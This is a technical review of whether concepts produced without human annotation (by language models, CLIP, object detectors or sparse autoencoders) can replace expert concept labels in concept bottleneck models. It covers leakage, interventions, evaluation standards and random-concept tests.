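# Can concepts found without human annotation replace human concept labels in concept-based models?

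## Concept-based models and what it would mean to replace human labels

A concept-based model is a neural network that makes its prediction using concepts people have words for. Given a photograph of a skin lesion, an ordinary image classifier returns only a probability of melanoma. A concept-based model first scores the lesion for features dermatologists look for, such as streaks or dots, and computes the probability of melanoma from those scores. A clinician who doubts the result can check whether the lesion has streaks.

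*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its standard form, the concept bottleneck model (CBM). The original method needs training examples in which a person has recorded whether each concept is present. Each such record is a human concept label, or an expert label when the person is a specialist. These labels are expensive to collect, and many newer methods instead take concepts from language models, models trained on images and text together, or patterns in another network's activations. Whether these annotation-free concepts are reliable enough to replace human labels depends on what the labels do in a CBM and what people want from the trained model.

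### The bottleneck and how developers train it

A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor, g, takes the input x (the pixels of a knee x-ray, say) and returns k numbers, one for each concept. The final classifier, f, takes those k numbers and returns the answer, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The layer of k numbers is called the bottleneck because all the information f gets about the image passes through it.

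Developers usually keep f simple. If it is a single linear layer, each concept has one weight for each possible answer, so anyone can read off how much "streaks" counted towards "melanoma". Koh and colleagues, however, make the concept predictor from a standard deep network by resizing one layer to k units, so how it gets from pixels to a streaks score is as opaque as in any other deep network.

Each training example is a triple: the input x, the human concept labels c, and the correct answer y. In what Koh and colleagues call joint training, both parts learn together by minimising one loss, summed over the examples:

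loss = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises a wrong final answer. The second penalises the distance between the model's score and the human label for each concept. λ sets how heavily the second term counts relative to the first. As λ approaches zero, the concept term vanishes, leaving an ordinary network with an unusually narrow layer whose units need not correspond to anything a person could name. Koh and colleagues tried a range of λ values and, among the models whose concept predictions stayed accurate, kept the one with the best final predictions. They chose λ = 1 for grading arthritis in knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for identifying bird species.

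They also tried two schemes that train the parts separately. In sequential training, g learns from the human concept labels first, and f then learns from g's outputs. In independent training, g learns in the same way, but f learns from the human labels and receives g's imperfect predictions only once the model is in use. A sequentially trained f can adapt to the usual errors of its concept predictor, and joint training can also change the concepts themselves if that improves the final answer. An independently trained f has learned how the true concept values relate to the answer, which is a disadvantage when it receives noisy scores but helps when a person types in a true value.

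In all three schemes, the human labels link a given unit to the word "streaks", so without them something else has to provide that link.

### Correcting a concept

A small example shows what the design is for. The two concepts come from the melanoma example in Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*; the numbers are invented. Suppose the final classifier computes

z = −2 + 3 × streaks + 2.5 × dots

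and turns z into a probability with the usual logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), flagging melanoma above 0.5. For one photograph the concept predictor returns 0.8 for streaks and 0.3 for dots. Then z = 1.15, the probability is 0.76, and the model flags the lesion.

A dermatologist looks at the same photograph and sees that the "streaks" are hairs lying across the skin. She sets streaks to 0 and leaves dots unchanged. Without any retraining, z becomes −1.25, the probability falls to 0.22, and the model no longer flags the lesion.

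An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a corrected value and lets the model predict again. Koh and colleagues imagine a CBM that grades a patient's arthritis partly from swelling. Correcting the swelling value changes the model's estimate, not the patient's condition. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but the two tend to occur together, so the correction can still make the grade more accurate.

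Many CBMs pass f unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so "present" has no obvious value. For their bird classifier, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the score over the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". A person who corrects such a model is therefore choosing a value on a scale that the model learned in training.

### Leakage

The dermatologist's correction makes sense only if the streaks score measures streaks. But a concept score may also contain information about the answer beyond the concept it is named after, which is called leakage.

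Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested an extreme case with handwritten digits. The task was to classify digits as odd or even, and the model had just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives. Because both concepts were absent from every image, a classifier given only the correct concept labels could do no better than chance. A classifier given the model's concept scores was right 69% of the time.

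This happens because the scores are graded. A score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance varies by digit. The two scores therefore work as rough coordinates for where an image sits among all the digits, and the final classifier learned to read parity from them. Mahinpei and colleagues used sequential training to make sure that the concept predictor was not trained to help with parity, because Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had reported leakage shortly before and attributed it to joint training.

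*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Concept i leaks about the task when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), where Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of the concept, Cᵢ is the true label and Y is the answer. In the digit example, I(Cᵢ; Y) is zero because the label never varies. A score can also leak information about another concept, as when the score for "streaks" contains information about "dots".

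Most researchers treat leakage as a fault, but Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model confined to that list will do badly on reptiles, and letting some further information through may be the only way to make it accurate. The argument is a good one for accuracy. It is less convincing for someone who reads the concept scores as the full reason for the model's answer, although Espinosa Zarlenga points out that an incomplete list could not have given the full reason anyway.

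### Two jobs that people do

"Human annotation" covers two jobs. The first is choosing the list of concepts the model may use and defining each one. The second is recording which of those concepts each example shows. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call the first job concept semantics and the second concept grounding, and note that earlier work had mostly left the distinction implicit.

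*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), a dermatology dataset, shows the two jobs of choosing concepts and labelling images. Two dermatologists drew up a list of 48 terms, such as "plaque", "scale" and "erosion", from the profession's lexicon and a standard textbook, and both approved every term before labelling began. One dermatologist then marked which terms applied to each of 3,230 images. Wah, Branson and colleagues divided the work differently for the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took its 312 attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to label its 11,788 photographs.

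Most of the cost comes from labelling. With m concepts, each example needs m judgements, so labelling the 3,230 SkinCon images for 48 concepts took about 155,000. Grouping related attributes reduces the number of questions. Workers labelling the bird photographs answered 28 questions per image instead of 312, because one question about belly colour settles 15 attributes, but that still comes to about 330,000 answers. Crowd workers can judge belly colour but cannot reliably tell a plaque from a nodule, which takes a dermatologist, whose time costs far more. A large set of images may also contain too few examples of some concepts. Only 22 of the 48 SkinCon concepts appear in 50 or more images.

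As a result, researchers keep returning to the same few datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of the 123 papers on CBMs they reviewed used the bird dataset. A newer dermatology dataset, SkinLex, is five times the size of SkinCon. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) reports that SkinLex was built by combining clinicians' existing annotations with text that experts had already written, using a language model to map the text onto the SkinCon terms. SkinLex relies on human expertise, but part of its labelling is automated, so the line between human and machine labelling can be blurry.

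A method can automate either job or both. A vision-language model (VLM), which can score how well a phrase fits an image, can label examples for a list that experts wrote. A language model can write the list as well. Both routes give machine-labelled concepts. Other methods give discovered concepts by first finding recurring patterns, which a person or a model then tries to name.

Separating the choice of concepts from their labelling makes failures easier to diagnose. Suppose a language model proposes "looks dangerous" as a concept for skin lesions, and a VLM scores images badly on it. Better scoring would not help much, because dermatologists would not agree on the right answers either. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, avoid this problem by giving every model they test the experts' vocabulary, so that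 only the source of the labels varies. That design excludes discovered concepts, because they have no human labels to compare with, at least until someone decides which human concept each one corresponds to.

### Reliable enough by what standard?

Task accuracy, how often the final prediction is right, is the easiest thing to measure. It needs no concept labels, so it is convenient for methods that lack them. But it should be interpreted cautiously, because the final classifier in the digit example beat chance by a wide margin using concepts that had nothing to do with the images.

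Concept accuracy is a more direct check. It measures how well the predicted concepts agree with human concept labels on examples the model has not trained on. A SkinCon term that appears in fewer than 50 of 3,230 images is absent from more than 98% of them, so a predictor that always outputs "absent" is more than 98% accurate but useless. For this reason, Debole and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half. A predictor that always outputs "absent" gets 0.5 on this measure.

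High concept accuracy does not guarantee strong concept alignment, which is how closely a learned concept matches what people understand by its name. Koh and colleagues use concept accuracy to estimate alignment, but they warn that if streaks and some irrelevant feature always appear together in the test images, a predictor that has learned the irrelevant feature will still score highly.

The third thing researchers commonly measure, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, is whether interventions help. This checks whether the final classifier uses the concepts as an expert would, which the two accuracies miss. The obvious test is to correct every concept and see if the predictions improve. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, object that nobody works like that, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and a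 busy expert will fix two or three. They call correcting a set of concepts harmful if it raises the average loss on the task, and they want a model in which correcting more concepts never raises that loss.

Correcting a concept accurately can make the model's diagnosis wrong. Suppose the invented lesion has the same numbers but is a melanoma, with no streaks and with dots that the concept predictor scored too low. The model starts at 0.76, which is the right diagnosis only because the false streaks offset the low score for dots. When the dermatologist removes the streaks, the probability drops to 0.22 and the model misses the melanoma. If she then sets dots to 1, the probability rises to 0.62. None of this involves leakage.

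The remaining standard concerns the person who reads the concepts. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that a concept is interpretable only to a particular person. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. A familiar word can be worse than an unfamiliar one if the reader attaches a different meaning to it than the labellers did. Part of what they ask for can be tested without readers, for example by holding the streaks in an image fixed, changing something else such as the colour of the lesion, and checking whether the streaks score changes. They regard passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient. Finding out whether people understand a concept as intended requires asking them.

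No agreed procedure combines these standards, as Knab and colleagues note, and a set of concepts can do well on one and badly on another. How much that matters depends on the use. A developer who wants a rough explanation of what a classifier responds to can use a vocabulary that is approximately right, provided the names are not misleading. An expert who corrects the model case by case needs concepts that can be checked by eye and a final classifier that responds sensibly to a partial correction. Skirzyński and colleagues would judge that use by whether the corrected model outperforms an ordinary black-box one. For routine work, they propose measuring the labour saved as the share of cases the model decides by itself minus the average share of concepts a person still has to check. A model that decides 80% of cases by itself and leaves a person to check an average of 10% of the concepts saves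 70%.

Auditing is the most demanding use of a concept-based model. Someone who has to certify that a melanoma classifier relies on streaks and dots, and not on the patient's skin tone, needs concept names that accurately describe what the concepts detect, and needs leakage to be small. High average accuracy is not enough. If a concept predictor is right 95% of the time but most of its errors fall on patients with dark skin, a developer browsing explanations may never notice, but an auditor who misses it has overlooked the kind of dependence on skin tone that the audit was meant to find.

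## How concepts are obtained without human annotation

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a CBM for ImageNet with 4,505 concepts. Recording by hand which concepts each image shows would take nearly six billion judgements. The model was trained without any of these judgements, in less than a day on a single graphics card.

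The main reason designers give for doing without human annotation is the cost of labelling. They also want CBMs for subjects where no concept labels exist, and some want concepts that the network actually uses, which a list written by people may miss. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides the resulting methods into bottom-up methods, which derive concepts from the images, and top-down methods, which start with a vocabulary.

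Many methods of both kinds depend on CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce a vector, and training pulls the vectors of a picture and its caption close together. The dot product of any picture's vector and any phrase's vector then measures how well the two match, so a developer can type "streaks" and get a score for every lesion in a dataset.

### Concepts learned from the task

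A developer can also start without a vocabulary. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces BotCL, in which the developer chooses only the number of concepts, 20 for handwritten digits and 50 for photographs. Each concept is a vector that the model learns during training. The model compares this vector with the image features at every location to map where the concept appears, then condenses the map into one activation between 0 and 1. A single linear layer predicts the class from the activations.

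With only the task to learn, a concept could become anything that helps classification. Wang and colleagues therefore add four terms to the classification loss, l_cls:

L = l_cls + λ_R l_R + λ_con l_con + λ_dis l_dis + λ_qua l_qua

The consistency term, l_con, penalises a concept that picks out different-looking features in different images. The distinctiveness term, l_dis, penalises concepts that resemble each other, and l_qua pushes activations towards 0 or 1. The remaining term, l_R, depends on the data. For digits, it requires a decoder to reconstruct the image from the concept activations alone. Photographs vary too much for this, so for them l_R rewards similar activations for images of the same class and dissimilar ones for images of different classes.

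The concepts have no names until a person looks at the images that activate each one most, along with the maps, and decides what the images have in common. In the digit model, one concept responded to the lower part of the stem of a 9, and when Wang and colleagues set it to zero, the decoder drew something like a 0. Another seemed to respond to the absence of the stroke that would have closed the loop in a 7.

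None of the added terms refers to anything a person would recognise. A pattern can be consistent and distinct and still have no name, and Wang and colleagues accept that discovered concepts may not match how people see the world. The version for photographs is also biased towards concepts that identify the class, because l_R encourages images of one class to share activations. This works against concepts such as "in flight", which vary between photographs of the same species.

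### Labels and directions from elsewhere

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), starts with a network that someone has already trained and looks for each concept as a direction among its features. To find the direction for "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma, the developer takes 50 pairs of images with and without a veil from any dataset that has the labels. The network turns them into feature vectors, and a linear classifier finds the boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, cᵢ, is called a concept activation vector. A new image x, with features f(x), then gets the score

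scoreᵢ(x) = ⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

which measures how far its features extend in the direction of the concept. For a classifier of skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from a separate dermatology dataset.

This route still relies on human annotation, but it reuses labels from existing images instead of requiring new ones for each dataset. The direction may capture any difference between the borrowed examples with the concept and those without it. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that these vectors depend strictly on the dataset used to find them. For example, if the images with veils came from a clinic whose camera took darker pictures, the direction would partly measure darkness.

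Where no labelled dataset exists, Yuksekgonul and colleagues use CLIP's text vector for a concept's name, such as "stripes", as the direction for that concept. They take the concepts from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph with entries such as "a cat has whiskers". For each class, they collect everything ConceptNet links to it by five relations, including having a part and being made of a material. No person chooses or labels the concepts, but the network has to be CLIP's own image encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that CLIP captures everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but is less reliable for specialised ones such as blue-whitish veils. Human labels are most expensive for these specialised concepts.

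When the concepts leave out too much, they add a second predictor that goes straight from the network's features to the answer. They fit it last, with the concept part fixed, so a user can remove it and see how well the concepts predict the answer alone. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, object that this amounts to combining a CBM with an ordinary black box. The objection is serious for someone auditing a melanoma classifier, because the second predictor could use skin tone without any concept showing it.

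### A language model writes the vocabulary

ConceptNet covers specialised subjects poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that it could not supply concepts for bird species such as the groove-billed ani, while GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could.

Yang and colleagues call their method LaBo. They have GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, using prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". A smaller language model splits the sentences into short phrases, and a simple text search removes the class names. From the candidates S_y for class y, LaBo then chooses a fixed number of phrases, C_y, that give a high value of

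F(C_y) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(c₁, c₂)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases c. D(c) is a negative entropy, which is high when CLIP's scores for a phrase concentrate on a few classes. With two classes, a phrase that fits both equally gets −0.69, and one that splits 90 to 10 gets −0.33. The second sum adds up the similarity φ between each candidate c₁ and the chosen phrase c₂ closest to it. This favours a varied selection over one with five versions of "brown head".

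LaBo uses CLIP's dot product as the concept score, so it trains only the final classifier and no concept predictor. The classifier starts with larger weights between each class and the phrases chosen for that class.

The language model can get the subject wrong. When asked about the bird of paradise flower, GPT-3 wrote about birds, and Yang and colleagues had to adjust the prompt. CLIP's mistakes are harder to notice because CLIP both helps choose the phrases and scores the images. If it consistently matches a phrase to the wrong class, D(c) will be high and the phrase is more likely to be chosen.

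Label-free CBM, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, works with any image network. It asks GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Five filters then shorten the list. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks, GPT-3 produced 177 phrases, and the filters worked as follows:

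1. Phrases longer than 30 characters go, leaving 174.
2. Phrases too similar to a class name go, including "a cat" and "vehicle", leaving 164.
3. Near-duplicates go. "4 wheels" is redundant beside "four wheels". This leaves 154.
4. Phrases that CLIP does not score highly on any of the training images go, including "legs" and "passengers", leaving 147.
5. After training, phrases that the network has not learned to reproduce go, including "a wheel" and "a house", leaving 142.

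The fourth filter removes phrases with low CLIP scores, although it is meant to remove concepts that are missing from the data. It can therefore remove concepts that are present, such as legs, which appear in CIFAR-10's many images of horses and deer.

To train a unit for a phrase, label-free CBM first computes CLIP's score for that phrase on every training image, which gives a list of numbers P. The unit computes its own list, q, from the network's features. Training then maximises the similarity between the two lists:

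sim(P, q) = (q̄³ · P̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖P̄³‖)

The bars mean that each list is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cubes apply to each number separately. The result is a cosine similarity, so it lies between −1 and 1. Cubing gives most of the weight to images that match strongly, because a score three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while a score one standard deviation above stays at 1. Oikarinen and colleagues drop any unit whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45.

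That threshold checks agreement with CLIP, so if CLIP mistakes hairs for streaks, a unit that makes the same mistake passes. Oikarinen and colleagues say that their method works best where CLIP performs well, and they recommend using existing concept labels for medical datasets that have them.

The vocabulary also depends on chance, because a language model gives different answers each time. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) generated a vocabulary five times for the same 100 classes, using the same three types of question and a newer OpenAI model. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of shared phrases by the number of distinct phrases, counting close synonyms as matches. The average was 0.48, which means that for two lists of equal length, about 65% of the phrases in one have a match in the other. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated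 their ImageNet vocabulary, task accuracy hardly changed, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could differ considerably. This variation is acceptable to someone who wants a rough idea of what a classifier responds to, but it is more of a problem for an auditor, who might receive a different explanation from a second run.

### An object detector labels the images

The label-free vocabularies still contained phrases for things that no photograph can show, such as "loud music" (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024, *VLG-CBM*). CLIP scores an image for "loud music" just as it does for "four wheels", so the phrase can end up in an explanation.

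VLG-CBM also uses a language model to write the list of concepts, but it replaces CLIP's scores with detections from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a phrase and gives each box a confidence. If a box for "red crown" exceeds a set confidence, the image is labeled 1 for that concept, and otherwise 0. VLG-CBM drops any phrase that never gets a box. The concept predictor then learns from these labels much as it would from human ones.

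Srivastava and colleagues also use the boxes to make extra training images. They crop a photograph to one box and label the crop with only that box's concept. This shows the network where the concept is, although a crop around a red crown may well include a beak that the label omits.

A larger problem is that, to save computation, the detector checks each image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. Every other concept gets a 0. If "yellow beak" is on the list for one species but missing from the list for another whose beak is also yellow, every photograph of the second species is labeled "no yellow beak".

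When each image is checked only for the concepts on its own class's list, the concept labels depend on the class, which the model is supposed to predict from the concepts. If a concept is on only one class's list, only images of that class can be positive for it, and learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, and their tests with random words in place of concepts support it. Checking every concept on every image would remove the problem, but they estimate that this would take about 300 GPU-days for ImageNet.

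Shi and colleagues used a similar method with another detector, OWLv2, and measured how often the zeros were wrong. People checked 453 concept-image pairs. When the detector had reported a concept, they agreed 90.7% of the time. They also checked concepts that had high activations but that the detector had never looked for in the image, and judged 72.9% of these to be present. This second group included only high activations, so 72.9% is not the error rate for all the zeros, but it shows that a concept can't be assumed absent just because the detector didn't look for it.

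To fix this, they leave unchecked concepts out of the loss. On ImageNet, a model trained this way had an average of 106 more unchecked concepts per image with an activation above 0.5, and its task accuracy was almost the same. They do not claim that all the additional activations are correct.

Detectors also have trouble with concepts that involve more than an object. Shi and colleagues compared true phrases such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" with false ones about the same objects, such as "dog resting beside a frisbee". OWLv2 accepted 97% of the false phrases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes images and text, accepted 19%, though it had an advantage because it had written the phrases.

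### Features first, names afterwards

Any top-down method can include a concept that the network cannot detect. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order by first finding the concepts that CLIP's image encoder already represents and then naming them.

They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a vector of features, a, as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a into activations h for the patterns, and its decoder rebuilds a from h. Training minimises

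‖SAE(a) − a‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total activation, so that most patterns stay at zero for any given image. Each pattern has a dictionary vector, which is what it adds to the reconstruction when active. The SAE learns from a large set of web images and needs no labels.

Because these dictionary vectors lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, Rao and colleagues can name each one after the word with the highest cosine similarity among the 20,000 most frequent English words. The named vectors then serve as a fixed bottleneck, so only the final classifier has to be trained for each new task.

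Each pattern is named with the closest word in the vocabulary, even if the match is poor. Rao and colleagues found that the names became less accurate as the similarity between word and pattern fell, and they expect a larger vocabulary to help. A list of common single words has no entry for "blue-whitish veil". They also acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee that a pattern corresponds to a human concept.

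Because the patterns come from the network, this approach gives designers the strongest grounds for saying that the network uses the concepts. De Santis and colleagues add that networks may contain knowledge that experts lack. They cite Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

Their own method, M-CBM, trains the SAE on the features of the classifier they want to explain, which need not be CLIP. To name a pattern the SAE has learned, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not. Half of the non-activating images closely resemble the activating ones, which helps bring out finer differences.

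They treat the resulting name as only a hypothesis about what the pattern does, so they do not use the SAE's activations as the bottleneck. Instead, they have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images for each name and train a new concept predictor on those labels. Each concept's loss excludes images that have no label for it, which avoids the false zeros of VLG-CBM.

GPT-4.1 labels 25 images at a time, arranged in a grid beside a second grid of strong examples. This costs $0.14 per concept, or about $370 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts, compared with $9,250 for labeling one image at a time. On the bird photographs, GPT-4.1's labels matched the crowd workers' labels 74% of the time with single images and 69% with grids, which fell to 66% without the examples. De Santis and colleagues warn that the crowd labels are noisy, so these numbers are better for comparing ways of prompting than for judging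 GPT-4.1.

The relabelling weakens the link to the original network. The SAE finds a pattern, but the final concept predictor learns from the labels GPT-4.1 gives the examples based on the pattern's name. The resulting concept reflects what the original network uses only if that name was right.

Concept names can be misleading. In the skin-lesion model, some concepts for ordinary moles had names that referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around a mole produced faint visual artefacts, which GPT-4.1 over-interpreted. An auditor would have good reason to worry that the classifier depends on skin tone, but could not tell from the names whether it does.

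Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also start from an SAE, applied to CLIP, but use it only to suggest phrases. A multimodal language model describes the images that activate each pattern most, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts. It also scores the candidates, with instructions to favour visible features and avoid shortcuts such as backgrounds. A selection step keeps the phrases whose CLIP text vectors, taken together, best rebuild the image vectors. Each image vector I then becomes a sum of text vectors,

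I ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_m c_m

with only a few weights above or below zero. These weights are the concept scores, and the final classifier sees only the rebuilt vector.

A weight in this sum measures how much a phrase helps to rebuild the vector alongside the other phrases, not whether the phrase is true of the image. Adding "dog" to the vocabulary could lower the weight of "fur" for the same photograph. Excluding shortcuts also has a drawback, since an auditor would want to see "ruler beside the lesion" on the list if the image encoder represents it.

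An SAE can produce thousands of patterns, too many for anyone to check. AnyBottle, which Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) present in *ANYBOTTLE*, is a method for keeping only the patterns a task needs. It requires a network with fixed weights, an SAE trained on its features, and a black-box classifier on top of the same network, called the teacher. It builds the vocabulary one pattern at a time:

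1. Predict the teacher's outputs from the patterns chosen so far, and record the remaining errors, R.
2. Take the images with the largest errors and find the regions that influence the teacher but not the current concept model.
3. Among the patterns active in those regions, add the one with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists the activations of pattern j over all images. The score measures how well the pattern accounts for the errors.
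4. Retrain the concept model and repeat until it comes close to the teacher's accuracy or stops improving.

The final classifier trains on lists of varying length, which always start with the patterns chosen first. It can therefore classify easy images from a few concepts and use more for hard ones. The procedure does not require CLIP, so Stammer and colleagues also apply it to text.

Naming comes last and covers a few dozen patterns. With so few, a developer can run automated tests that edit an image, for example changing an object's colour but not its shape, and record whether the activation changes. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names.

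AnyBottle selects concepts that reflect what the teacher has learned, including any shortcuts. If the teacher recognises melanoma partly by the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious lesions, the vocabulary may well include a ruler pattern. This would be useful to an auditor if the pattern were correctly named, but of little use to a clinician who wants to correct medical concepts.

### The routes compared

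| Method | Source of the vocabulary | Source of the concept scores or labels | Where errors can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL, by Wang and colleagues | Training on the task; the developer sets the number of concepts | The trained model | Patterns may match no human concept |
| Post-hoc CBM with borrowed labels, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues | An existing labelled dataset | People, for other images | The direction may capture quirks of the borrowed images |
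| Post-hoc CBM with text directions, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues | ConceptNet | CLIP | Gaps in ConceptNet; specialised concepts that CLIP represents badly |
| LaBo, by Yang and colleagues | GPT-3, then a selection that uses CLIP | CLIP | Misunderstood class names; CLIP errors that also affect the selection |
| Label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues | GPT-3, then five filters | A predictor trained to match CLIP | Vocabulary varies between runs; the final check is against CLIP |
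| VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-3, then the detector | Grounding DINO | Unchecked concepts count as absent, so labels reveal the class |
| Discover-then-Name, by Rao and colleagues | An SAE on CLIP; closest common word as the name | The SAE | The closest word may be wrong |
| M-CBM, by De Santis and colleagues | An SAE on the classifier; names from GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, for about 1,000 images per concept | Wrong names, which then guide the labelling |
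| Sparse decomposition, by Gong and colleagues | An SAE on CLIP; phrases from language models | Weights that rebuild CLIP's image vector | Scores depend on the other phrases in the vocabulary |
| AnyBottle, by Stammer and colleagues | An SAE, with selection guided by a teacher | The SAE | Shortcuts copied from the teacher; wrong names |

Five of these ten methods take their concept scores from CLIP or from features inside it. If CLIP represents blue-whitish veils badly, all five can fail on them. Agreement between two of these five methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

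Several of the designers would still involve people in part of the work. Oikarinen and colleagues think automatic vocabularies may work best with help from an expert, who can add the concepts a language model misses. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the labelling to a VLM and has experts label as little as 1% of the data.

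## Task accuracy and the random-concept test

The usual argument for replacing human concept labels is based on task accuracy. If a model trained without these labels identifies birds as well as a model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels, the labels seem unnecessary.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a CBM trained on the crowd workers' labels identifies the right species in 73.75% of the bird photographs with 112 concepts, and in 72.09% with only 16. It reports 74.06% for Label-free CBM, which uses none of those labels.

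### Accuracy close to a black box

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because accuracy depends heavily on the image network underneath the concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, switching to a newer network raised the accuracy of a plain classifier without concepts from 91.3% to 96.6% on 100 ImageNet classes. A fairer measure is the gap between a CBM and a black-box classifier built on the same network.

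Such figures exist for two 2026 methods that start from SAE patterns, AnyBottle (Stammer and colleagues) and M-CBM (De Santis and colleagues).

| Method | Task | Concepts | Gap to the black box (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBottle | 10 easy ImageNet classes | 34 | +0.3 |
| AnyBottle | 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| AnyBottle | 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| AnyBottle | 15 types of machine | 110 | +0.3 |
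| AnyBottle | 102 types of flower | 166 | +1.1 |
| AnyBottle | 7 types of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |
| AnyBottle | Topics of news stories | 94 | −0.2 |
| AnyBottle | Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 100 | 0.0 |
| M-CBM | 200 bird species | 278 | −3.0 |
| M-CBM | 7 types of skin lesion | 73 | −5.2 |
| M-CBM | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 2,648 | −4.0 |

The AnyBottle figures and M-CBM's figure for skin lesions use balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight however common it is. The M-CBM figures come from models limited to about five concepts per prediction, a restriction that lowers accuracy.

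On most of these tasks, using a bottleneck reduces accuracy only slightly. The drop is largest for both methods on skin lesions, where a replacement for expert labels would be most useful. Even there, AnyBottle comes within about two points of its black-box teacher, although Stammer and colleagues describe that teacher as weak.

These results support replacing human labels only if the accuracy comes from what the concepts mean. Researchers can check this by swapping the concepts for meaningless ones and measuring how far accuracy falls.

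### Roman law and random strings

An early version of the random-concept test used CLIP without a bottleneck. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waffle". Other researchers had used GPT-3 to add descriptions to these phrases, such as "which has a round shape", and averaged the similarities. Across eight datasets, the descriptions raised average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.56%. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m", and got 58.57%.

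They attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of the prompt. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description for each class, which is hard to explain if CLIP was benefiting from the descriptions' content. Their result has limited relevance to CBMs because every prompt still contained the class name. Adding a broad category such as "food" to the random prompts raised the average to 59.47%, so meaning also helped in that form.

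*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* applies the test to actual bottlenecks. It uses one vocabulary of words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "emperors" and "magistrate", and another of 2,500 random strings, such as "yeoxs". With either vocabulary, a CBM built like label-free CBM classified images from 100 ImageNet classes with more than 85% accuracy, compared with about 88% for a relevant vocabulary from GPT-3.

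De Santis and colleagues tested VLG-CBM, which labels images with an object detector, by replacing each of its bird concepts with a phrase such as "bird pizza". They kept the word "bird" so that the detector would find some matches. The model came close to black-box accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction, and real concepts did no better. This happens because the class-by-class labelling described earlier can turn "bird pizza" into another name for a species.

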